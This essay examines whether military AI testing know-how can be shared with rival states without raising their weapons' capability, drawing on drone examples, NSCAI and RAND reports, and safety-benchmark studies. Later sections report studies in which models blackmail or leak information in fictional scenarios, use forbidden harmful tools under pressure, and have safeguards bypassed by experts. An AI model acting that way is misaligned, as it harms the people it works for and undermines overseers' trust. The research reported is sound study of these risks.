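# Whether military AI assurance knowledge can be separated from capability knowledge

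## What is military AI assurance knowledge, and what would separating it from capability mean?

Military AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system will behave as the armed force using it intends, and also the evidence itself. Armed forces use AI to pick out targets in video, guide drones, sort intelligence and advise commanders, and the people who test these systems have built up know-how, some of it public and some of it secret. A malfunctioning weapon can kill the wrong people or start a fight that neither government wanted, so a state has reason to care how well its rivals test their systems, and might even want to help. But help with testing may also give the rival better weapons. Assurance knowledge is separable from capability knowledge if a state that shares it (the giver) can make the systems of a rival (the recipient) less accident-prone without making them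 more dangerous to the giver.

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it on AI and defence. A chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, warned that the United States could not assume other countries would test their AI weapons properly. The commissioners thought unintended escalation could follow if a system failed to perform as designed, if opposing systems interacted in untested ways, or if a person or machine misread a signal. They thought Russia and China were likely to field less rigorously tested systems than the United States. For Russia, they could point to ground robots that had performed poorly in Syria. For China, they relied more on the absence of published rules, which is weaker evidence because a secret testing process may still be strict.

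### What can go wrong, and what testers do about it

Suppose a drone recognises vehicles using a camera and a machine-learning model, which is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers collected thousands of pictures of tanks, lorries, buses and ambulances, labelled each one, and adjusted the model's internal numbers until its labels matched theirs. In flight, the model gives each vehicle a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An operator, or the drone's own software, uses these to decide whether to attack.

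Suppose the engineers took all their pictures in summer and the drone flies in January. Snow covers the outlines that the model relied on, so its error rate climbs. Specialists call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. The shift can also be in the proportion of vehicles that are tanks, even if the vehicles look the same. Suppose the engineers test the model on pictures in which half the vehicles are tanks, and it correctly labels 98 per cent of the tanks and 98 per cent of the other vehicles. In that test, 98 of every 100 tank alarms are right. Over a motorway with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the same model will flag about 10 tanks and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 990 vehicles, so two in three alarms will be false.

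The same example shows what calibration means. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.7, 90 per cent of the time when it is 0.9, and so on. Testers check this by sorting the model's answers into bands of similar confidence and comparing, in each band, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. A common summary figure is the expected calibration error:

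ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers. If the drone attaches a confidence of 0.98 to every tank alarm, the gap for those alarms is close to zero on the engineers' pictures but about 0.65 over the motorway, where an operator who trusted the number would be badly misled. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but inaccurate, for example if it is right about tanks 60 per cent of the time and always attaches a confidence of 0.6.

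An opponent can cause other failures by building decoys or painting patterns on vehicles to mislead the model. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving right answers despite such attempts. Still other failures start outside the model, such as when the radio link drops at the wrong moment or a commander sends a drone built for open country into a city.

Testers try to find all of this before an enemy or an accident reveals it. They score the model on labelled pictures it has never seen, separately for each season, sensor and type of vehicle. They alter pictures to see which changes make it fail. They fly the drone against decoys on a range, and they work out with operators what would happen if each part failed. The US Defense Department calls this work test and evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether engineers built the system to its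 specification, and validation means checking whether it does the job in the field. According to NSCAI, the department tied this work to decisions through a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which required senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous system before development began and again before fielding, and required more testing if a system's operating state changed.

Testing a drone does not change it. If the test shows that the drone fails over snow, its owner can then retrain it on winter images, which makes it a better weapon, or ground it in winter, which makes it safer but less useful. Much of the disagreement about sharing test results is about which of these the recipient would do.

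### Six kinds of assurance knowledge

"Assurance knowledge" ranges from textbook ideas to classified fault reports. An argument about sharing one kind may not hold for another, so it helps to distinguish six kinds.

| Kind | What it consists of | An example from the drone |
|---|---|---|
| General concepts | Ideas and vocabulary for thinking about failure | A model can go wrong when the season or the mix of traffic changes |
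| Processes | Ways of analysing, recording and managing hazards, and rules on who approves what | After every software update the drone goes back for testing |
| Technical methods | Procedures and algorithms for measuring or correcting a model's behaviour | A way to bring overstated confidence down to its true level |
| Software tools | Programs that run the tests, such as simulators and test harnesses | A program that feeds the model altered pictures and scores its answers |
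| Data | Labelled examples, sensor recordings, libraries of how military objects appear to a sensor | Infrared recordings of tanks at known distances |
| Findings about particular systems | Test results, known faults, limits on safe use | At dusk this model takes buses for tanks |

The list runs roughly from general to specific. Anyone can teach the concepts in a lecture, but a finding is of little use to someone who doesn't deal with the system it describes. Findings also differ by whose system they describe. A giver might disclose faults in its own drone to warn about a whole class of designs, or help the recipient find faults in the recipient's drone.

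In practice, these kinds of knowledge are mixed together. The giver can share a test harness, which is software, without its test pictures, but it isn't immediately useful without them. A blank form for recording hazards contains only process knowledge, but filling it in for a real drone adds findings. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, draws on nearly everything in the table. Some know-how is never written down because engineers learn it by working beside people who already have it.

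Most public discussion uses a coarser division. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, separates technical from nontechnical cooperation. It counts risk management frameworks, agreed danger thresholds and lessons from running a safety institute as nontechnical, and finds them less risky to discuss with China. This division is a sensible start, but it counts both a published algorithm for measuring calibration and a library of infrared tank images as technical, though sharing them with a rival would have very different effects.

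### A test for separability

Capability is what a system can do. For a weapon, that means how well it achieves its military purpose against an opponent, so a high score on a set of test images is at most evidence of capability. Capability uplift is how much better the recipient performs militarily than it would have if the giver had handed over nothing.

With those terms, separability can have a working definition. Sharing a piece of assurance knowledge is separable from capability if it makes unintended harm by the recipient's systems less likely while leaving three things roughly unchanged:

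- the recipient's effectiveness against the giver;
- the giver's secrets;
- the giver's ability to defeat the recipient's systems.

Unintended harm here means harm the recipient did not want to cause, such as an ambulance hit by mistake, a peacetime attack on the giver's patrol, or a false alarm that sets off a crisis. A drone that destroys the giver's tank in wartime, as ordered, is effective, so that harm does not count as unintended.

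Knowledge can meet some of the three conditions and fail others, so the test needs all of them. Infrared recordings of the giver's own tanks might stop the recipient's drone from mistaking buses for tanks, but they would also make it better at finding the giver's tanks and reveal how those tanks look to a sensor. A detailed test plan might leave the recipient's drone no better than before and still reveal the conditions in which the giver expects to fight. If the giver points out that a certain camouflage net makes the recipient's drone misread everything beneath it, the drone will perform as before on a clear road with no nets, but the giver will have lost a way of hiding from it.

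NSCAI also expected secrecy to limit the evidence states would share about their own weapons. It thought states were unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the code in their weapons, because doing so would endanger the systems' security. It proposed research into ways of giving other countries confidence that an AI weapon works as intended without disclosing operational details, for example through records of operation that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check.

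The test measures uplift against what the recipient would have learned without the gift, not against what it knows today. Sharing a document that is already on a public website, such as the 2012 directive, therefore produces no uplift, however useful the document is. When the knowledge is not public, the gift is often best measured in time. If the recipient's engineers would have found the same method in eight months, the gift saves them eight months. A RAND commentary considers the argument that China's researchers will sooner or later discover most of what American researchers know, so holding back only delays them. It accepts that there is some truth in this, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. The benefit of sharing is limited in the same way. If the recipient would soon have fixed the fault itself,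 the gift prevents only the accidents that would have happened in the meantime.

Separability is also a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the recipient's circumstances as well as on the knowledge. In the motorway example, the drone raises 30 alarms, 10 of them for real tanks. Suppose the giver's help halves the false alarms from 20 to 10. If the recipient has 30 missiles, fires one at every alarm and never misses, it destroys 10 tanks with or without the help, but with the help it hits 10 other vehicles instead of 20 and has 10 missiles left to use later. If it has only 15 missiles and picks among the alarms at random, it destroys 5 tanks on average without the help and 7 or 8 with it. The same knowledge looks nearly separable in the first case but raises the number of tanks destroyed by half in the second. Deciding what counts as "roughly unchanged" therefore takes judgement, and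 a giver will have to weigh a small gain in capability against the accidents it expects to prevent.

### Where the question came from

The idea of sharing AI safety technology with a rival draws on nuclear history. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code, and during the Cold War the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. The precedent is attractive because a lock makes an unauthorised launch harder and appears to add nothing to the warhead's explosive power or the missile's accuracy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts in his work on nuclear safety assistance that Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" in 2020. At the time, Matheny directed a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on the national AI commission.

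NSCAI took up the idea a year later. It recommended that the Defense and Energy Departments fund research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming advanced autonomous weapons, and said the methods could be shared with Russia and China "if appropriate". In an endnote that comes close to stating the separability problem, the commissioners said they did not know whether AI had any equivalent of the PAL, meaning a technology that would reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without also significantly raising the system's military performance. Any sharing would have to be decided case by case.

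The commissioners were more reserved about testing than about locks. They wanted American officials to impress on Russia and China the need for rigorous testing, and they wanted to develop shared testing standards with allies, but they did not propose giving rivals the means to test. RAND later described a wider problem that applies to all AI, including civilian systems: the United States has an interest in safer Chinese AI, but many of the techniques that make a system safer can also make it more capable.

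Official contact between the two countries has since grown, mostly around civilian AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, and treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A few days before the summit, a group of American and Chinese security experts had urged both governments to prepare for cases such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear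 command network, which might leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US-China dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was a plan for advanced models in general, not for weapons. Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nothing reported up to early December 2026 commits either military to showing the other how it tests the AI in its weapons.

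## Why do some people say that reliability work is capability work?

Some people argue that a state cannot make a rival's AI more reliable without also making it more dangerous. Their first premise, which is older than machine learning, is that reliability is part of what makes any weapon effective, because a weapon that works more often destroys more targets. Their second is that most of what engineers do to make an AI model more dependable also makes it better at its job.

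### Reliability as a factor in a weapon's effect

Military engineers have long treated reliability as part of a weapon's effectiveness. In the early 1960s, an American advisory committee measured a weapon system's effectiveness by its readiness at the start of a mission, its dependability during the mission, and what it can do when it works. According to the *Maintainability, Availability & Operational Readiness Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, reliability contributes directly to both readiness and dependability. A US Defense Department reliability handbook, hosted by the navy's ship-engineering command NAVSEA, also defines effectiveness as the ability to meet specific mission requirements, and describes equipment as unusable if it fails too often for anyone to count on it.

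Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a drone is ready to fly 80 per cent of the time when a commander calls for it. If it flies, it recognises its target 70 per cent of the time, and if it recognises the target, its guidance holds up under jamming 60 per cent of the time. The chance of a hit is then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

Now suppose testers discover that the drone misses tanks in snow, and engineers fix the fault, which raises recognition to 0.9. The chance of a hit becomes

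0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432

Over 1,000 missions that is 432 hits instead of 336, or 29 per cent more from the same weapons. Mechanics who kept more drones ready to fly would increase the number of hits, just as programmers who improved the model would. An improvement of ten percentage points helps most where the drone is weakest. It adds 17 per cent to the hits if it is made in guidance, but only 12.5 per cent if it is made in readiness.

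However, the calculation covers only hits on real targets. It does not count an ambulance that the drone destroys by mistake, so a change that prevented only such mistakes would leave the answer at 0.336. The premise about weapons therefore shows that reliability work is capability work only when it raises one of the three factors. The claim that all reliability work is capability work also depends on the premise about machine learning.

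### The same levers in machine learning

A machine-learning model has fewer separate parts than a lorry, whose brakes engineers can improve without touching the engine. The model's behaviour comes from one large set of numbers, which developers improve mainly by collecting more data, training better or making the model larger. If they add winter pictures to a drone's training data, the drone stops mistaking snow-covered ambulances for tanks, and it also gets better at finding snow-covered tanks.

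A method developed to raise a model's score on a safety measure sometimes also improves its general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks or reasoning on typical problems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this unintended gain a "capabilities externality". The paper finds that the overlap runs in both directions. Pretraining, the initial training on a large general collection of data, makes a model both more accurate and more robust. Work on truthfulness, a safety goal, can consist of making a model more accurate, better calibrated or more honest, and greater accuracy is also a gain in capability.

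Their best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people several answers from a language model and ask which they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. Some researchers developed the method for safety reasons, to make models do what people want. But people prefer competent answers, so training on their preferences also makes the model more useful. *InstructGPT* and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, came out of this work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which aimed to improve the method, concedes that its motive was safety but that the work might also add to capabilities.

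Researchers disagree about how much RLHF added. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it between 2017 and 2020. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, that others would increasingly have taken up RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers account for a small part of total progress because there are few of them. A critic replied in a comment that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less successful GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. A defender of the research answered that this would be 2 to 5 per cent of a year's spending on AI, and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, progress towards human-level AI would have been one to four weeks slower.

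These figures are rough guesses, and the comparison behind them is poor because OpenAI changed more than the feedback training between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But the disagreement is about capability uplift, the gain over what would have happened anyway. Someone can accept that RLHF made models more useful and still think the research brought those gains forward by very little.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, applied the idea to relations between states. They distinguished two risks that the word "externality" covers. Joint safety research might advance the best AI anywhere, or it might help a rival catch up with the leader. A state that shares a method it already uses runs only the second risk, which is the one that matters for a weapon. They also pointed out that safety research can make a system more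 suitable for deployment, so a rival could gain even if the model itself did not improve.

Reliability and capability are still different things. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. It accepts that this is true at the limit, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can safely claim complete certainty. Short of perfection, two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. For example, two drones might each be wrong 10 per cent of the time, one only at dusk and the other at random. The owner can ground the first at dusk and trust it for the rest of the day, but has no such remedy for the second. The paper also contains one of the better arguments for seeing reliability work as capability work. Rabanser and colleagues expect reliability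 testing to speed up AI development, because developers have to understand where a model fails before they can build a more capable one.

Other people welcome the overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay addressed mainly to capability researchers, recommends projects that advance both capabilities and alignment. That is sensible advice for a company improving its own product, but the overlap is a problem for a state deciding what to give a rival, because sharing reliability work could also make the rival's systems more capable.

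### Functions that only restrain

The main reply to the argument is that some safety functions can only restrict a weapon's use. An abort command calls off an attack. A geographic limit stops a drone from firing outside a set area. An authorisation code prevents unauthorised use of a drone, as a permissive action link (PAL) does for a nuclear weapon. Developers can also train a strike-planning language model to refuse requests for attacks on hospitals.

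Each of these adds another factor to the calculation above, and that factor can never be greater than 1. If the authorisation code reaches the drone in time on 98 per cent of missions, the chance of a hit falls from 0.336 to 0.329. If every enemy tank is inside the box, the geographic limit adds a factor of 1, which leaves the chance of a hit unchanged. Neither makes the drone better at finding tanks or flying through jamming. A commander might send the drone on more missions because it has an abort command, but that gain would come from the commander's decision, not from better performance on any one mission.

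### Withholding fire at low confidence

A rule that restrains a drone from firing when its confidence is low can either raise or lower the number of hits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone force has 100 opportunities to fire. If it takes them all, 70 shots hit the right target and 30 hit something else. A rule to hold fire below a certain confidence then stops 24 of the wrong shots and 7 of the right ones. Hits fall to 63 and wrong strikes fall to 6. But the force has fired only 69 weapons, so hits per weapon rise from 0.70 to 0.91.

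As with the false alarms over the motorway, the effect on the force's strength depends on how scarce its weapons are. The table assumes that the force has 100 weapons and fires at targets as they appear, and that the proportions stay the same.

| Opportunities to fire | Hits without the rule | Hits with the rule | Wrong strikes without the rule | Wrong strikes with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
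| 80 | 56 | 50 | 24 | 5 |
| 100 | 70 | 63 | 30 | 6 |
| 111 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 7 |
| 145 | 70 | 91 | 30 | 9 |

Below about 111 opportunities, the rule reduces hits. This happens when a force has plenty of weapons and its targets are fleeting, such as missile launchers that fire and drive away within minutes. If the force withholds a shot, it loses the target, and the launcher may fire again. Above 111 opportunities, weapons are scarce and the rule increases hits. At 145, the force gets 30 per cent more hits from the same stock.

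A state that taught this rule to a rival short of missiles would therefore make the rival's attacks more careful and more deadly. If the rival had missiles to spare, the rule would reduce its hits by a tenth, which is safer for the state that shared it but gives the rival a reason not to use it. A geographic limit takes some effort to misuse as a targeting aid, but a confidence threshold is just a number that a commander can lower in wartime.

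The rule works only if the model's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination, and measure it by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. A well-calibrated model can still lack discrimination. If it attaches the same confidence to every answer, no threshold can separate its good shots from its bad ones. A correction that rescales confidence scores without changing their order improves calibration but not discrimination. It helps the recipient interpret the scores and choose a threshold, but doesn't help it separate good shots from bad ones. Better discrimination does, and the recipient could use it to choose which targets to attack as well as which to leave alone.

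### Does better training teach restraint?

If the methods that make models more capable also made them more reliable, larger and better-trained language models would be better at abstaining, or declining to give a definite answer, when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 models, using a mixture of questions that they could and could not properly answer. One asked how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Making a model larger had almost no effect on how often it abstained when it should have. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even though it made models better at problems that did have answers.

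Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared newer reasoning models with versions that lacked the reasoning training, and again traced the weakness to that training. The training raised performance but lowered restraint, so the two cannot be a single quantity. This is good evidence against the strong form of the premise about machine learning.

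It is less clear whether developers can add restraint without adding anything else. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten short training steps corrected a reasoning model's failure to abstain when a question lacked a necessary premise. The model's internal activity already indicated that the premise was missing, so the training only had to connect that signal to its behaviour. This training seems to have added only restraint. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that when developers train models to abstain, most of the apparent benefit comes from better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain. It notes that earlier researchers had seen the same thing in classifiers, the type of model that labels vehicles in the drone example.

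The paper also describes an older approach that avoids the problem by leaving the model unchanged and accepting only answers above a chosen confidence level. The rule in the drone example takes this approach. A giver that shared the rule would know that it had not improved the recipient's model, though it might still have helped the recipient use its missiles better. If the giver shared a training method instead, it would need to measure the method's effect on ordinary accuracy as well as on safety, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advise.

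### Safety as a threshold

Some safety specialists object to discussing safety in terms of capability. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, argue that safety in defence has an established meaning, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and that engineers can judge it only for a stated use in a stated environment. On this view, an armed force can learn very little about whether a particular weapon is safe from a general test of what a model can do. They accuse AI companies of replacing the established methods with such tests to get their products into military use sooner.

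This only partly separates the two ideas. Khlaaf and Myers West object to broad claims about what AI models can do, but they don't argue that safety is unrelated to how well a weapon performs. They list performance, reliability, robustness and availability among the properties that safety-critical systems need, and they warn that lower safety thresholds could put American forces at a disadvantage against China. If they are right about that, helping China meet higher thresholds might remove a disadvantage for Chinese forces.

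Their approach is still useful because a threshold specifies a result without specifying how to achieve it. Engineers grade protective functions by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade in the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce allows a function to fail at most 10 per cent of the time, which cuts the risk at least tenfold. The rule in the drone example lets through 6 of 30 wrong shots, a failure rate of 20 per cent, so it cuts the risk only fivefold and doesn't meet even that grade. The drone's owner could meet it by raising the confidence threshold and giving up more hits, by keeping the drone away from roads that civilians use, or by retraining the model. Retraining would probably also make the drone better at finding tanks, while keeping it off civilian roads would not.

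## Do safety scores rise with general capability?

If reliability work and capability work were the same, AI models that do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning would also do well on tests of safety. Researchers have checked this by scoring many models on both kinds of test. On about half of the safety tests in common use in 2024, scores tracked capability closely. On the rest, they rose only weakly with capability or fell as it increased. Later studies found that this relationship can change with the scoring rule or the choice of models. All of these studies compare finished models, whereas a state deciding what to share needs to know what happens to a rival's model when its owner receives a new safety method.

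### One capability score per model

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out the standard way to measure the link between safety scores and general capability. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They studied 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions.

They began with a table that had one row for each model and one column for each of 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Because the tests use different scales, they adjusted each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then reduced the 12 columns to a single number by a method called principal component analysis:

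capability score of model i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

Here z_i1 is the model's adjusted score on the first test, and w₁ is the weight of that test. The method picks the weights that spread the models as far apart as possible, with the requirement that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The resulting sum is the first principal component. If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at medicine too, one sum will capture most of the differences between models. This component captured 70.8 per cent of the variance among the chat models and 78.3 per cent among the base models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest chat models in the group, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

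Finally, they compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety test, having first turned every safety test round so that a higher score meant a safer model. They used Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both orders are the same, ρ is 1. If one is the reverse of the other, it is −1, and if they are unrelated it is close to 0. Ren and colleagues write these figures as percentages, so their 78.7 per cent is a ρ of 0.787.

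The capability score for image models was simpler, just the share of photographs a model labeled correctly in ImageNet, a standard collection. The calibration tests covered 44 ordinary image models. The adversarial robustness tests covered 63 models that developers had trained on pictures altered to mislead them, a method called adversarial training.

### What the 2024 figures look like

Two of the tests whose scores rose with capability measure how well a model's answers please people. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had a correlation of 62.1 per cent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so Chatbot Arena tracked capability about as closely as another capability test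 would.

Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40 per cent low. That threshold is a convention, and 26 models are too few to tell with much confidence which side of it a test falls on. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to nearly 70 per cent. The large differences between tests are more informative than the exact values.

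| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing people | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Robustness, language models | Reading puzzles chosen because they fooled older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| | Three sets of attempts to talk a model out of its refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Robustness, image models | Unaltered photographs that models find hard (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
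| | Photographs altered slightly to mislead the model | −41.8% |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% (language), 15.2% (images) |
| | Brier score | 95.5% (language), 98.5% (images) |
| Bias | Questions whose text does not settle the answer (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| | Questions whose text does settle it (BBQ) | 76.8% |
| Misuse | Lack of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

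The robustness figures matter most for weapons. Better image models also did better on photographs that happened to be difficult, and the two were very strongly correlated. But among the adversarially trained models, those that were more accurate on ordinary photographs tended to be worse at resisting deliberate alterations. "Robustness" covers both, though recognising tanks in fog is a different problem from recognising tanks that an enemy has painted with patterns to fool the model.

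The calibration figures come from two ways of scoring the same thing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Ren and colleagues explain its high correlation by splitting it into two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The Brier score can be written as (c − a)² + a(1 − a), where c is the model's confidence in an answer and a is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one drone always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Another always states 0.6 and is right 60 per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the badly calibrated drone gets the better score because it is more accurate. The root-mean-square calibration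 error uses only the first term, and its correlation with accuracy is low.

The two sets of bias questions also come from a single test. Capable models do well when the text settles the answer, because they only have to read it well. When the text leaves the answer open, they were no better than less capable models at holding back from guessing, and perhaps slightly worse, which fits the later abstention results described above. The misuse figures are nearly true by definition, because the test counts a model as safer the less it knows. An armed force might want some of that knowledge in its own model, in which case making the model "safer" in this sense would lower its military value.

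### Different metrics and models give different answers

The models in that study are now several generations old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on safety tests for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. When R-Judge was scored by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation was 0.16 when the same answers were scored by the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe.

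For the drone, this is the difference between scoring how well it sorts all vehicles and scoring only how often it leaves ambulances alone. The first score partly measures military capability, because it rises when the drone finds more tanks. Finding more tanks doesn't raise the second score, but a drone could get a perfect score on it by never flagging any vehicle as a target.

R-Judge's official metric, the F1 score, has the opposite flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags as unsafe with the share of its flagged records that are actually unsafe. A program that flags every record scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the proportion of unsafe records. In R-Judge p is 0.527, so this program would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

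The choice of models matters as much. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found that those better at recognising safe records tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A government that tested only a few models could easily find a correlation that would disappear if it tested more.

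The researchers also put the models in fictional situations where blackmailing someone or leaking information would serve the model's goal. More capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding such acts across 21 models. For the same models, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation for avoiding blackmail and leaking weakened to −0.16. Chance could explain this change, so it is unclear whether the early pattern was an accident or newer models differ.

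Researchers can also design a test so that skill hardly affects the score. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models two tools for the same job and warned them not to use one because of the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, and messages put the model under growing pressure to finish. Any model could have used the forbidden tool, so the score reflects behaviour rather than ability. The score's correlation with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was only about 0.10. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, use by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent of cases, although the model's abilities had not changed.

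### Accidental changes and deliberate attacks

The best recent evidence that reliability rises with capability comes from testing models on harmless changes to a question. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) took 100 examples from each of six datasets and gave nine models 24 versions of each example, with different wording, stray characters or altered settings. They counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Performance explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in robustness, a correlation of about 0.96.

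Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right has few chances to contradict itself. But the models were far more consistent than they would have been if they had made random errors at the same rate. On the easiest dataset, they gave the same answer every time on 81 to 94 per cent of examples, compared with the 33 to 54 per cent expected from random errors.

A larger problem is that each data point is one model on one dataset, and the datasets range from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. Much of the correlation therefore comes from some tasks being easier than others. Two models that perform similarly on the same task can still differ a good deal in robustness. The larger and smaller versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were one point apart in performance on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was robust on 78 per cent of examples and the smaller on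 56 per cent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to strong adversarial attacks, where the evidence is different. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to the effort its developer put into them. When it tested two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the other's.

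Some results cast doubt on the idea that capability protects models from accidents but not from attacks. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) damaged the information given to agents, without trying to attack them. They removed facts from a request, added irrelevant ones, or put errors into procedures, earlier conversation and tool descriptions. Ten recent models lost an average of 22 per cent of their score on one set of office tasks and 26 per cent on another set of tasks. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on a general capability index, yet on the first set of tasks the Pro version lost 4.4 per cent of its score and the Flash version 46.6 per cent.

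*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026), by contrast, proves that for a much simplified kind of language model, the worst shift in its tasks that it can tolerate grows at least with the square root of its size, measured by the width of one internal component. Quadrupling that width therefore doubles the shift the model is guaranteed to withstand. Experiments on 21 real models, all small by current standards, broadly agreed with the theory. This is a reason to expect size to help even against a worst case, though the proof covers only models that learn a simple numerical rule from examples, a much simpler task than recognising a painted tank.

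### Image and radar recognition

Most of these studies used language models, but image recognition is closer to what a drone does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of adversarially trained image models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, before and after a strong attack. Two models that each got 75.3 per cent right before the attack got 38.8 and 47.0 per cent right after it.

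The same data contain three models from one family that differ mainly in size. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy under attack rose from 43.1 to 47.0 to 49.6 per cent. Ordinary accuracy rose only from 74.5 to 75.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 photographs. So a larger model of the same type, trained the same way, can be clearly harder to fool but hardly better at ordinary recognition.

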